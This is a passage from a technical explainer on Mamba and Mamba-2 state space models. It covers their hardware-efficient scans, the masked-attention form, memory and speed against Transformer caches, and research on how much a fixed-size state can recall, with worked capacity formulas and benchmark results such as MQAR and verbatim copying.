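A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller and faster memory on the chip. For most operations other than matrix multiplication, moving data between the two takes longer than the arithmetic. Gu and Dao therefore wrote a single program that loads x, Δ, A, B and C onto the chip, computes the decay factors there, runs the scan, multiplies by C and sends only the outputs back. Keeping the expanded states out of main memory cut the traffic by a factor of about N and made the scan 20 to 40 times faster than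 a standard implementation. If a sequence is too long for the chip, the program processes it in pieces and carries the last state of each piece into the next.

Training also includes a backward pass through the network, which calculates how each parameter affected the error and needs the intermediate states again. The program recomputes them from the inputs instead of storing them, which is faster than reading them back from main memory. As a result, two Mamba layers need about as much memory for training as one attention layer and one feed-forward layer.

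### Mamba-2: one decay number per head

The scan still works on individual numbers, while a GPU's fastest circuits multiply whole matrices. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) changed the layer to use those circuits, creating Mamba-2. Most architectures have since switched from the original Mamba to Mamba-2, according to *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post by Mamba-3's developers.

Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, usually of P = 64 or 128 channels. All the channels in a head share one gate and one decay rate, and so do all N state entries of each channel. The state of a head is a matrix H with P rows and N columns, and the update is

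$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + x_t B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t C_t$$

Here $x_t$ holds the head's P inputs, $a_t$ is a single number between 0 and 1, and $B_t$ includes the factor $\Delta_t$. In the original Mamba, each of a channel's entries could fade at its own rate, but in Mamba-2, opening the gate to store "C 7" fades everything in that head by the same factor, so content that must last longer has to go in a different head. Dao and Gu describe this as trading a little expressive power for faster training.

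The Mamba-2 paper, "Transformers are SSMs", kept the original design's sharing of B and C across channels and tested the alternatives. In models of about 126 million parameters, sharing B and C across heads while giving each head its own x produced a perplexity of 11.66. Sharing x and either B or C produced about 12.6 with the same total state size.

Mamba-2 also changes the block. It computes Δ, B and C directly from u, alongside x and z, so that a model split across several GPUs needs one exchange of data per block instead of two. In Dao and Gu's equations, only x then passes through the convolution, so the write vector at the token 3 would contain no direct information about the token B. In practice, Lahoti and colleagues note, models often apply the convolution to B and C as well.

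### The same layer as masked attention

Substituting the update into itself gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1})\,(C_t \cdot B_s)\,x_s$$

This is again attention without the softmax, but the layer now multiplies each query-key score $C_t \cdot B_s$ by a single number, the retention from s to t. For a whole text at once, with one row per token in each of the matrices C, B and X, it becomes

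$$Y = (L \odot CB^\top)\,X$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For three tokens, the decay mask L is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ a_2 & 1 & 0 \\ a_3a_2 & a_3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in L stop a token from using later tokens, and the other entries are retentions. If every a equals 1, L is the ordinary causal mask and the layer is plain linear attention. In the worked example with "A 6 B 3 C 7", each pair counts as one step with a = 0.905, so the last row of L is 0.82, 0.905, 1. These are the fractions of A's, B's and C's digits that remained at the end.

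This form is possible because all N entries share a single decay number. If each entry had its own decay, each would need its own mask, and the layer could not compute the matrix product $CB^\top$ first and apply the decay afterwards.

The masked form suits the hardware well but shares attention's quadratic cost, while the recurrence avoids that cost but makes poor use of the matrix circuits. Mamba-2 combines them by cutting the text into chunks:

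1. Within each chunk, it computes the outputs with the masked form, as if the state had been empty at the start of the chunk.
2. It computes the state that each chunk's own tokens would leave behind.
3. It runs the recurrence from chunk to chunk to find the true state at each boundary.
4. It adds to each output whatever the query reads from the state that entered the chunk.

The four tokens in the table above can be split into two chunks of two. Starting from a zero state, the first chunk ends with a state of 3 and the second with a state of 1. The second chunk's total decay is 0.4, so the recurrence combines them in one step, 0.4 × 3 + 1 = 2.2. For the output at token 4, masked attention over tokens 3 and 4 supplies 1, and the state carried in from the first chunk supplies the other 1.2.

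Lahoti and colleagues count about $8TN^2$ operations per head for a sequence of $T$ tokens when chunk length, head width and state size all equal $N$. For 4,096 tokens and $N = 128$, that is 0.54 billion operations. Applying the masked form to the whole sequence at once would take 8.6 billion by the same count, and the ratio between the two doubles whenever the sequence length doubles.

Dao and Gu found that their program ran two to eight times as fast as the original Mamba's scan. It was also faster than FlashAttention-2, an optimised attention program, on sequences of about 2,000 tokens or more, and six times faster at 16,000. These figures are for the sequence mixer alone. A whole Mamba-2 model may still train more slowly than a Transformer on short texts, because half of a Transformer consists of feed-forward layers, which run very efficiently.

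The advantage over the original Mamba is greatest when the state is large. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained 8-billion-parameter models of both kinds with a state size of 128, eight times the original default. The original Mamba was almost three times slower, so they left it out of their longer training run.

### What each design costs in memory

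Per head, with head width equal to state size N, the costs after T tokens grow as follows:

| | Attention | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work to process the whole text in training | $T^2N$ | $TN^2$ |
| Work to generate the next token | $TN$ | $N^2$ |
| Numbers to keep for generation | $TN$ | $N^2$ |

Concrete sizes make the memory row easier to judge. An 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 with 56 layers, 128 heads, head width 64 and state size 128 carries

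$$56 \times 128 \times 64 \times 128 = 58{,}720{,}256 \text{ numbers}$$

or 117 MB at 16 bits per number. A Transformer with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128 stores

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536 \text{ numbers per token}$$

The key-value cache reaches the size of the Mamba-2 state after 896 tokens, perhaps two pages of text. At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up 16.8 GB, 143 times as much as the state.

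Both layouts belong to real models. Waleffe and colleagues trained the Mamba-2 model, which *Beyond State Capacity* also examines. They list 56 layers, a width of 4,096, an expansion factor of two, a head width of 64 and a state size of 128. Doubling the width gives 8,192 channels, or 128 heads of 64 channels each. The model also keeps the last few inputs to each short convolution, but these add only 2 or 3 percent to what it keeps.

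The Transformer is Llama 3 8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and 8 key-value heads. *RefineKV* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, gives a head width of 128 for the 3.1 version.

The length at which the cache becomes larger than the Mamba-2 state depends heavily on the Transformer. Waleffe and colleagues' comparison Transformer has 32 key-value heads instead of 8, so its cache passes the state after only 224 tokens. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed entry of 1,152 bytes per token and layer, compared with 4,096 for models with Llama 3's arrangement. With these smaller entries, a 32-layer model's cache would pass the Mamba-2 state at about 3,200 tokens. For a book-length text, it would still be many times larger than the state.

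### Speed

In 2023 Gu and Dao reported that Mamba generated text with four to five times the throughput of a Transformer of similar size. They attributed this to larger batches, meaning more texts processed at once. An 8-billion-parameter model's weights take up about 16 GB, which all the texts in a batch share, but each text needs its own state or cache. With the layouts above, the remaining space on an 80 GB GPU, if nothing else used it, would hold about 540 Mamba-2 states, whatever the length of the texts. The same space would hold about 120 Llama 3 caches of 4,096 tokens, or three of 128,000. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the length of the texts, so a single multiple such as "fivefold" describes only one setting.

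Newer measurements separate reading from writing. *Mamba-3 Part 1* gives times on an H100, a data-centre GPU, for 128 texts at once. The Transformer is Llama-3.2-1B running on vLLM, a heavily optimised serving program, and the Mamba-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters. In the last two columns, each model reads the given number of tokens and then writes as many again. All times are in seconds:

| Tokens | Transformer, reading | Mamba-2, reading | Transformer, reading and writing | Mamba-2, reading and writing |
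|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 4.45 | 4.66 |
| 1,024 | 0.52 | 1.02 | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| 4,096 | 2.08 | 4.02 | 58.64 | 37.22 |
| 16,384 | 12.17 | 16.22 | 976.50 | 149.02 |

The Transformer processes the prompt faster at every length in the table, so Mamba-2 would save no time here on a task with a long prompt and a one-word answer. Mamba-2's advantage is in generating text. Its total time grows fourfold from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, in proportion to the length, while the Transformer's grows almost seventeenfold.

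On still longer inputs, Mamba-2 also processes the input faster. In *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context*, Mitra, Karami and colleagues (2025) ran small models on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. On short inputs, the Transformer Qwen2.5-0.5B produced its first token up to 1.9 times faster than a Mamba-2 model with 780 million parameters. At 32,000 tokens, Mamba-2 produced its first token 2.65 times faster and each later token three times faster. At 57,000 tokens, a Transformer used 1,492 joules and a state space model used 370. Transformers ran out of memory at around 65,000 tokens, but Mitra and colleagues used a basic software setup and did not try moving part of the cache elsewhere, so that limit is not fixed.

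The state stays the same size during generation, but for every new token the GPU has to read all of it from main memory and write it back, with very little arithmetic in between. Lahoti and colleagues estimate about 2.5 operations per byte moved, whereas an H100 can perform about 295 in the time it takes to move a byte when multiplying matrices. Generation speed in these layers therefore depends mainly on the size of the state, and doubling N to store more of the text roughly doubles the time of each update.

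## Estimating what the state can hold of a prefix

A larger state slows generation, so anyone choosing N needs an estimate of how much a given state can hold. The estimate depends on what the model must do with the prefix. A small state is enough for a text of any length if the model's predictions depend on only a few running totals. But if a later question could be about any detail of the text, the state has to hold every detail, and a long enough text will exceed its capacity.

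### When a summary is enough

Suppose a first-order Markov chain generates zeros and ones, so the probability of each digit depends only on the digit before it. It has produced 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 so far. In this string, 0 was followed by 1 three times and never by 0, while 1 was followed by 1 three times and by 0 twice. These four counts and the last digit are enough to predict the next digit as well as the full string would. The string 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 has the same counts and last digit, so a state can represent both strings identically without losing any information needed for prediction. The counts and last digit together form a sufficient statistic. After a thousand digits, the counts fit into 40 bits, while storing the digits themselves can take a thousand.

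Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained small Mamba-2 models on strings like these. Every string came from a new chain with randomly drawn odds, so a model could not memorise the odds in training and had to estimate them from the prefix. For two symbols, the best possible estimate is

$$P(\text{next} = j) = \frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta}$$

Here n is the number of times the current digit has already had a successor, and $n_j$ is the number of times that successor was j. The constant β depends on how the experimenter draws the odds, and is 1 if all odds are equally likely. In the example, the next digit is a 1 with probability (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 percent. Adding β prevents the estimate from ruling out an event, such as 0 following 0, just because it hasn't happened yet.

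A single Mamba layer closely matched this estimator, including on chains whose odds depend on several previous digits, while a Transformer needed two layers. In the trained Mamba models, the convolution places the current token beside the previous one, and the layer adds that transition to a running total in the state. The decay factors stay close to 1, so old counts don't fade. The read vector then selects the counts that belong to the current digit. If the odds depend on the last k digits, the convolution has to span k + 1 tokens.

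The selection gate is almost unnecessary in this task because no transition goes out of date. Bondaschi and colleagues therefore added a switch token, which appeared 1 percent of the time and started a new chain. With this change, the best strategy is to clear the counts at every switch. The trained model did so, with a decay factor near 0 at the switch token and near 1 everywhere else.

The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the experiments. Bondaschi and colleagues constructed weights that reproduce the estimator exactly, but only for first-order chains, and the construction needs as many state entries per channel as there are symbols. They also proved a lower limit for longer contexts. To stay within an error ε of the best estimate for a binary chain of order k, any recurrent model, however deep, needs a state of at least

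$$2^k\,(1-3\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon) \text{ bits}$$

Each additional digit of context doubles this minimum. With ε at 0.01 and k at 20, it is several million bits. Language also has a much larger vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a table of counts for every possible pair would have 67 million cells, so a language model's state can hold only a rough version of that table.

### What a language model's state leaves out

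Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to reconstruct text from the state. They froze the weights of pretrained Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and ran each model on passages of 4 to 256 tokens. For each passage length, they trained a second Mamba model, the decoder, to reproduce the passage from the first model's final state. They scored the overlap between the original and the reconstruction, with 100 for a perfect match.

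For the 130-million-parameter model, the score was 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. The score at 4 tokens is weak evidence about the recurrent state, because the decoder also received the convolution's stored inputs, which cover the last four tokens. At the longer lengths, the decoder had to get almost everything from the recurrent state.

The copies omitted numbers most often. On 256-token passages of news text, they left out 50.8 percent of the numbers and 35.8 percent of the names of organisations. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose state is about five times as large, these rates fell to 22.7 and 12.3 percent. When a copy contained a wrong number, it was rarely close to the correct one. These numbers were typically two or three characters long, and the typical error was two characters.

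| 256-token input, 130M model | Score |
|---|---|
| Web text | 69.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 |

Hossain and colleagues suggest that rarity in the training data contributes to these losses. In a sample of that data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the" or "this", appeared about 16,000 times. Predictability probably also matters. A decoder trained on English can often restore "the" without information from the state, but it can't infer a phone number. Consistent with this, omissions were more common in passages that the language model predicted poorly.

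The scores are best read as a minimum for what the state holds. If the decoder rebuilds a number, the state must have contained it or at least made it easy to infer. But a number it fails to rebuild may still be there in a form it never learned to read, a limitation that Hossain and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also don't settle whether early or late tokens are reconstructed less accurately. They write that tokens at the start of a passage were omitted up to six times as often as those at the end, but the caption of the corresponding figure reports more errors at later positions. A decoder that writes from left to right may also accumulate errors as it goes.

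A shortage of raw storage can't explain the losses. The smallest model's state has 24 × 1,536 × 16 = 589,824 numbers, or 9.4 million bits at 16 bits each. A passage of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 needs at most 4,000 bits. But these models learned to predict the next token, and that training didn't directly reward them for storing a passage word for word.

### How the state stores a pair

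A table of transition counts can also store facts. After "B 3", the cell for "B, then 3" contains a 1, so the 3 can be read from the row for B. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained single-layer models on MQAR and found a compressed version of this table in the models' state (*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*).

A full table for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens has over a million cells, nearly all of them empty. The compressed version replaces each token with a code, a list of numbers that overlaps only slightly with the codes of other tokens. In "A 6 B 3 C 7 B", it works like this:

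1. The embedding gives every token a code of D numbers.
2. The convolution combines each token with its predecessor, so at the 3 the layer has the codes of both B and 3.
3. A projection shortens B's code to N numbers, which become the write vector. The layer multiplies the code of 3 by this vector and adds the resulting grid to the state.
4. When B comes up again, its shortened code becomes the read vector. The layer gets back the code of 3 at nearly full strength, plus traces of 6 and 7.
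5. The model compares this mixture with the code of every token in the vocabulary and outputs the best match.

This is linear attention with a convolution in front of it. The dot product of the query's code with a stored key's code is close to 1 for the matching key and close to 0 for the others. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a large set of vectors can be mapped to far fewer dimensions while their dot products barely change.

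The convolution also combines tokens that don't belong together, such as the 6 and the B in "6 B". The trained models avoided most of the resulting clutter by encoding keys and values in separate directions. This is easy in MQAR, which draws keys from one half of the vocabulary and values from the other, but in ordinary text the same word can be a key in one sentence and a value in the next.

To check that trained models use this mechanism, Koren and colleagues projected the state back onto the vocabulary. The raw state looked like random numbers, but the projection closely resembled the full table, with large entries where the input contained a pair. Huang and colleagues constructed a different, exact solution for a Mamba layer, which gives each possible key its own state entry. N must then equal the number of keys in the vocabulary, but it doesn't have to grow with the length of the text.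 Koren and colleagues found trained models with N = 32 that solved a task with 512 possible keys, so the keys must have shared entries.

They also removed parts of the block one by one, using a test with 16 key-value pairs in 64 tokens, D = 64, N = 16 and a vocabulary of 128. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when they removed the decay, the output gate or the nonlinearity after the convolution, and when they shortened the convolution from four tokens to two. Without any convolution, it fell to 6 percent, or one in 16, which is the success rate of choosing at random among the values that appeared.

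The model didn't need the decay here because the strings were short and any pair might come up in a query. Those reasons don't apply to a long text full of filler. The convolution may also matter less in deeper models. Bondaschi and colleagues found that it became relatively less important for language modelling as they added layers, perhaps because other layers can perform the same function.

### From noise to a recall probability

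Since the codes overlap, every stored pair adds a little noise to every answer. Koren and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let F be the number of pairs and V the size of the vocabulary. If the codes are random vectors of length one, the overlap has a variance of about 1/N between two different keys and about 1/D between two different values.

The correct token gets a score of about 1. The score of a wrong token would ideally be 0, but two kinds of overlap disturb it. Each of the F stored pairs leaks through with a strength equal to a key overlap times a value overlap, which contributes a variance of 1/(ND). The code of the correct value also overlaps a little with that of the wrong token, which contributes 1/D. The total variance is

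$$\sigma^2 = \frac{F}{ND} + \frac{1}{D} = \frac{F+N}{ND}$$

One wrong token rarely scores high by chance, but there are V − 1 of them. The highest of V random scores is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ standard deviations above the mean. Recall succeeds if the correct score, which has noise of its own, beats that one:

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aF+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50 percent and Φ(2) = 98 percent. The constant a is 1 when a single query follows the pairs. For MQAR it is about 5/4, because random padding between the queries creates some accidental pairs.

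With V = 1,024, the second square root is 3.72. For D = 64 and a = 1, the formula gives:

| N | Pairs | Noise σ | Highest wrong score | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 97% |
| 16 | 64 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 44% |
| 64 | 64 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 97% |
| 64 | 256 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 44% |

With 64 pairs and N = 16, the best wrong token scores about as high as the correct one, so recall succeeds only about half the time. Quadrupling N to 64 lowers the noise again.

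The formula can also be solved for the number of pairs. For 95 percent recall, the first square root must exceed the second by 1.64, which gives

$$F = \frac{N}{a}\left(\frac{D}{(\sqrt{2\ln V}+1.64)^2} - 1\right)$$

With D = 64 and the same vocabulary, this comes to 1.2 pairs per unit of N, or about 20 pairs for N = 16. Doubling N doubles the number of pairs, and doubling D to 128 raises it by a factor of 2.8, to about 55. If D is below 29, no value of N is enough, because the values' own codes overlap too much. Vocabulary size matters less. Raising V from 1,024 to 50,000 lowers the 97 percent in the top row to 84 percent.

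A model can name the correct token as long as that token scores highest, even without a clean copy of its code. The state can therefore hold somewhat more pairs than it can separate perfectly. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) puts the limit for perfect separation at d pairs for a state of d × d numbers.

For a model with several layers, the formula uses N multiplied by the number of layers. Koren and colleagues tested this with one layer of N = 12, two layers of N = 6, three of N = 4 and four of N = 3. Each model recalled about 38 percent. Splitting the channels into heads that share their write and read vectors, as Mamba-2 does, leaves the prediction unchanged.

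### How far to trust the formula

Koren and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified, purely linear Mamba with no decay or output gate. They then trained such models over a wide grid of values for N and D, and the accuracies were close to the predicted curve. For each combination they kept the best of three to five training runs, since they wanted to know whether a solution exists, so a single run may do worse.

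The full Mamba layer follows a curve of the same shape, but only after halving *a*, an adjustment that was chosen to fit the data. The adjustment makes a large difference in the middle of the range. For MQAR with 64 pairs, N = 16 and D = 64, it raises the prediction from 32 to 71 percent.

Two further checks suggest that the middle percentages are rough. The term $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ overstates the highest wrong score. A finer approximation in the same paper gives 3.12 instead of 3.72 for V = 1,024, which would raise the table's 44 percent to 68. In the other direction, tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 and inputs of up to 4,000 tokens showed recall falling more steeply with vocabulary size than the formula predicts. The formula is more reliable for judging whether a state is comfortably large, far too small or near the limit.

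Results from related models support the same scaling. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports one recalled pair for every 32 numbers of state at a vocabulary of 8,192, and one for every 36 at 32,768. State size mattered more than the number of parameters or the arrangement of heads. When F is much larger than N, the formula of Koren and colleagues predicts 90 percent recall at one pair per 31 and one per 34 numbers for the same two vocabularies, close to the reported values. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), a gated form of linear attention needed a larger state to reach 90 percent accuracy as the number of pairs grew, while softmax attention was almost perfect throughout.

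These estimates all assume that the state keeps its pairs at full strength. If one pair in the table's top row fades to half its strength while the other 15 don't, the predicted recall for that pair drops from 97 percent to a little under 50 percent. The estimates therefore apply to a long text only if the gates meet Huang and colleagues' condition and sum to a small value over the later tokens.

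A state without decay also can't distinguish a new pairing from an old one. Koren and colleagues tested strings in which each key appeared several times with different values and only the last one counted. A single linear layer did no better than picking one of that key's values at random. Two layers did better because the lower one can look up the old value and the upper one can then write the difference between the new value and the old. For text whose facts keep changing, an estimate therefore needs to account for changes to existing pairs as well as the number of pairs.

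Whether the results from these small models hold for language models remains largely untested. Koren and colleagues gave pretrained Mamba-2 models lists of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values. Recall fell as the lists grew, and the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, did best. But the three smaller models did not rank consistently by size, so the trend only roughly agrees with the formula.

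### A limit for every fixed-size state

The recall circuit is one way to use a state, and a better design might store more in it. However, *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) uses an argument about two people to prove a limit that applies to every design.

Anna has the text and Ben has a question about it. Anna runs the model over the text and sends Ben the final state. Ben continues from that state, feeds in his question and gets the answer. Anna doesn't know the question, so the state must work for every question Ben might ask. Ben could also restart from the same state with each question in turn and recover every answer, so the state must contain all the answers at once.

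A recurrent model therefore needs a state that grows at least in proportion to n to perform associative recall over n tokens. The same holds for looking up the token at a given position and for checking whether a token has occurred more than a given number of times. A Transformer of constant size can do all three tasks, but its cache grows with the input.

Letting the model reason in writing before it answers doesn't help, because Ben's model starts from Anna's state and can't recover what the state lacks, however much it writes. The argument assumes that the question comes last. If Ben could tell Anna the question first, she would need to send only one answer.

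Some tasks need recall even though they don't appear to. Wen and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether a list of connections between points forms a tree, a network in which exactly one path connects any two points. They showed how to encode a string of bits in the connections so that one last connection makes the answer depend on whether two neighbouring bits differ. A model that always answers correctly must have stored the whole string. In their experiments, small Mamba models that wrote out their reasoning got worse quickly as the number of points grew from 16 to 64.

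Wen and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule out recall in recurrent models. It says that the longest text from which a model can reliably retrieve anything grows in proportion to its state. Koren and colleagues give a version with explicit numbers. If a state has S numbers of b bits each, and the model recalls F values from a vocabulary of V, half of it values, with error rate δ, then

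$$bS \ge (1-\delta)\,F\log_2(V/2) - 1$$

This minimum grows with F and log V in the same way as the size the recall circuit needs. In that sense the circuit is close to the best possible, as Koren and colleagues say, but the two amounts are far apart.

### Raw bits and usable capacity

In the table above, 64 pairs were too many for N = 16 and D = 64. Each value is one of 512 tokens, which takes 9 bits, so the 64 values take 576 bits. The block doubles the width, so the state has 2,048 numbers, which can hold 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. The 64 values therefore overload the circuit even though they take less than 2 percent of the bits the state can hold.

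The measurements on linear attention give a similar figure. One pair per 32 numbers means 512 bits of state for a value that carries at most 13 bits, or about 2.5 percent. Most of the remaining space can't hold more facts, because the circuit spreads every pair across the whole state and the correct answer has to stand out from the noise.

A trained model may not reach even this usable capacity. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) proposes a measure called rank utilisation, the number of directions a state effectively uses divided by the number it has. If a state has 64 directions but concentrates nearly everything in about 8, its utilisation is about one eighth. Pairs stored in so few directions interfere with one another much more than you would expect from the state's nominal size.

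For a large model, the usable capacity is still considerable. A phone book with 150 ten-digit numbers needs about 5,000 bits, at about 33 bits per number. The state of the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model has 58.7 million values, or 939 million bits, nearly 190,000 times as much. One layer has about a million of those values, enough for about 29,000 pairs at 36 values per pair. The phone book would need only 1,500 pairs even if every digit were a separate fact. Yet Waleffe and colleagues found that their pretrained Mamba models did much worse than a comparable Transformer at looking up phone numbers in only about a thousand tokens of text, far too little to fill the state.

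## Testing recall of earlier tokens

An estimate of the state's capacity can't replace a recall test, because a trained model can fail to retrieve a number that its state has ample room for. The common tests differ in how many items the state must hold, how closely the surrounding text resembles those items, and whether the question comes before the text, so a model can pass one test and fail another.

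| Test | Task | What it isolates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQAR | return the values of several keys from a list of random pairs | storing and matching many pairs | long filler, keys of several tokens, real language |
| Verbatim copying | repeat a whole text | storing everything in order | choosing what to keep |
| Phonebook lookup | return one number from a list of names and numbers | exact recall when any entry may come up | recall amid unrelated text |
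| Needle in a haystack | return one fact hidden in unrelated text | keeping an item over a long distance | storing many similar items |
| Real documents | answer from a document, or predict a repeated name | recall in ordinary use | the difference between recall and general knowledge |

### Guessing floors in MQAR

A model can answer some MQAR queries correctly without matching keys to values, just as it could guess among the digits in "A 6 B 3 C 7". If a list has 16 pairs with different values, picking one of those values at random is right 6.25 percent of the time. That is about 500 times the accuracy of picking a random token from a vocabulary of 8,192 (about 0.01 percent), but it requires no memory of which value goes with which key.

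The floor rises when values can repeat. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, draw each value from only 26 tokens. A random value from a list of 16 pairs is then right with probability

$$\frac{1}{16} + \frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{26} = 9.9\%$$

The second term covers cases where the model picks the wrong pair but that pair has the same value. For 32 pairs the same sum gives 6.8 percent, the floor Boesch and Wee report. A model could do better by answering with the value that occurs most often in the list. Among 16 values drawn from 26, the most common value appears about 2.5 times on average.

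| How the model guesses, with 16 pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| any of the 26 possible values | 3.8% |
| a random value from the list, all values different | 6.25% |
| a random value from the list, repeats allowed | 9.9% |
| the commonest value in the list, repeats allowed | about 16% |

Because it is hard to anticipate every such shortcut, Boesch and Wee also use a control that exposes shortcuts in general. After training, they shuffle which value belongs to which key, run the model on the new list, and count the old value as correct. If "B 3" has become "B 7", a model that looks up B now answers 7, which is marked wrong. A model that answers with the most common value gives the same answer as before, so its score doesn't change.

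Under this re-pairing control, one Mamba-2 model's score on 16 pairs fell from 99.9 to 2.4 percent, and another's score on 32 pairs fell from 84.9 to 4.2 percent, so both were using the pairing. A one-layer attention model scored between 11 and 17 percent with or without re-pairing, so it had learned nothing about the pairs. This fits the fact that an induction head needs two layers of attention.

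### Making a comparison fair

One model may beat another on MQAR simply because it has a larger state. Boesch and Wee gave every model in their main comparison a state of 1,024 numbers. On 32 pairs, the official Mamba-2 program scored 86.7 percent with a state size of 16 and 100 percent with a state size of 64. At a width of 128, all the models solved every setting, so the test can't be used to compare them at that width.

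The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters nearly as much. At a shared learning rate, Mamba-2 scored 86.7 percent, while a version of DeltaNet, a linear attention model that replaces a key's old value instead of adding to it, scored 96.7 percent. When each model used the best of three rates, the scores were 95.5 and 100 percent, so the choice of learning rate accounted for more than half of the original gap.

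Results also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the training examples. Over 20 seeds, plain DeltaNet scored anywhere from 9 to 93 percent on 32 pairs. In the first three seeds, adding decay appeared to lower the score by 32 points. Over all 20, the average was 56.1 percent without decay and 51.8 percent with it, a difference easily explained by chance. When results vary this much, the number of successful runs is more informative than the average.

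Arora and colleagues varied both the model's width and the string's length, and kept the best result from four learning rates. Their two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved MQAR at every length up to 512 tokens. H3, Hyena and RWKV, attention-free designs that predate Mamba, scored above 90 percent only when their width was at least the number of tokens.

### Keys that are easy to confuse

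In standard MQAR, every key is a single, distinct token. Names in real text often share parts, so a model that has read about "Anna Maria Smith" and "Anna Maria Jones" must use all three words to tell them apart. In *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, Rochau (2026) built a version of the test with keys of this kind. Each list holds 32 pairs, and at the harder levels one key may appear at the start of another or inside it.

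| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per key | 1 | 2–4 | 5–12 |
| Tokens per value | 1 | 2–6 | 5–12 |
| Tokens in the text | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 89.3% | 69.6% (67–73) |
| Mamba-2 | 100% | 91.7% | 42.0% (30–66) |
| Mamba-3 | 99.9% | 76.6% | 27.8% (14–48) |
| Attention | 100% | 22.2% | 1.1% (0–2) |

The scores are averages over three seeds, with the range in brackets for the hard level. Each model has two layers and 1.2 to 1.4 million parameters, and the three Mamba versions have a state size of 128. On the hard level, Rochau tried three learning rates for each model and kept the best.

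The easy level doesn't separate these models. On the hard level, all three runs of the original Mamba beat every run of its successors, even though the successors had 16 to 18 percent more parameters. But three seeds is a small sample for scores that vary this much. In an extra trial at a lower learning rate, Mamba-3 scored 3, 11 and 74 percent. The 74 is higher than any of the original Mamba's scores in the table, so Mamba-3 can represent a good solution, but training seldom reaches it.

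These results don't show that Mamba recalls better than attention. The attention model keeps every token and solves the easy level perfectly, so something other than lost memory kept it from learning the harder task. Rochau notes that the learning-rate trials don't cover every way of tuning the model. Its score therefore doesn't show the best result it could reach.

The percentages are also for single tokens, not complete values. If the original Mamba's errors on the hard level were independent, it would get all of an eight-token value right about 6 percent of the time. The figure could be much higher if the errors cluster in a few values.

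### Copying a text word for word

Copying makes the greatest demand on memory, since the model has to reproduce everything. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for any model with a fixed-size state. Let the text have L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so that there are $D^L$ possible texts. After reading, the model writes its copy from the state alone, so each state leads to one copy. A model with S possible states can therefore copy at most S different texts, and on random texts

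$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{S}{D^L}$$

If the state has fewer than $L\log_2 D - 1$ bits, the model gets more than half of the texts wrong. For 1,000 random letters, this threshold is about 4,700 bits. The smallest Mamba that Hossain and colleagues examined has a state of 9.4 million bits, so the theorem does not rule out that it could copy such a text.

A Transformer can copy text by searching the original for the last few tokens it has written and outputting whatever came next. This fails only if the same run of tokens occurs twice. For 300 random letters and runs of five, the chance of a repeat is below $300^2/26^5$, or 0.8 percent. When Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated runs of five or more letters in the text, the accuracy of trained Transformers began to fall, which suggests that they use this method.

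They then trained Mamba models and Transformers of about 160 million parameters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy. In another experiment, every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly and was then tested on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's score dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training. The Transformers' scores fell more slowly, and one Transformer with a position scheme designed for the task stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

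The Transformers' results depended heavily on how they encoded position, so this second experiment measures adaptation to new lengths as well as memory. The scoring also exaggerates small differences, because a copy counts as correct only if every letter is right. A model with an independent 99 percent chance of getting each letter right would copy 5 percent of 300-letter strings without error.

Jelassi and colleagues compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same dataset. They gave each model two copies of a web passage, followed by the passage's first word, and asked for a third copy. The smallest Pythia model they tested, with 410 million parameters, did far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion.

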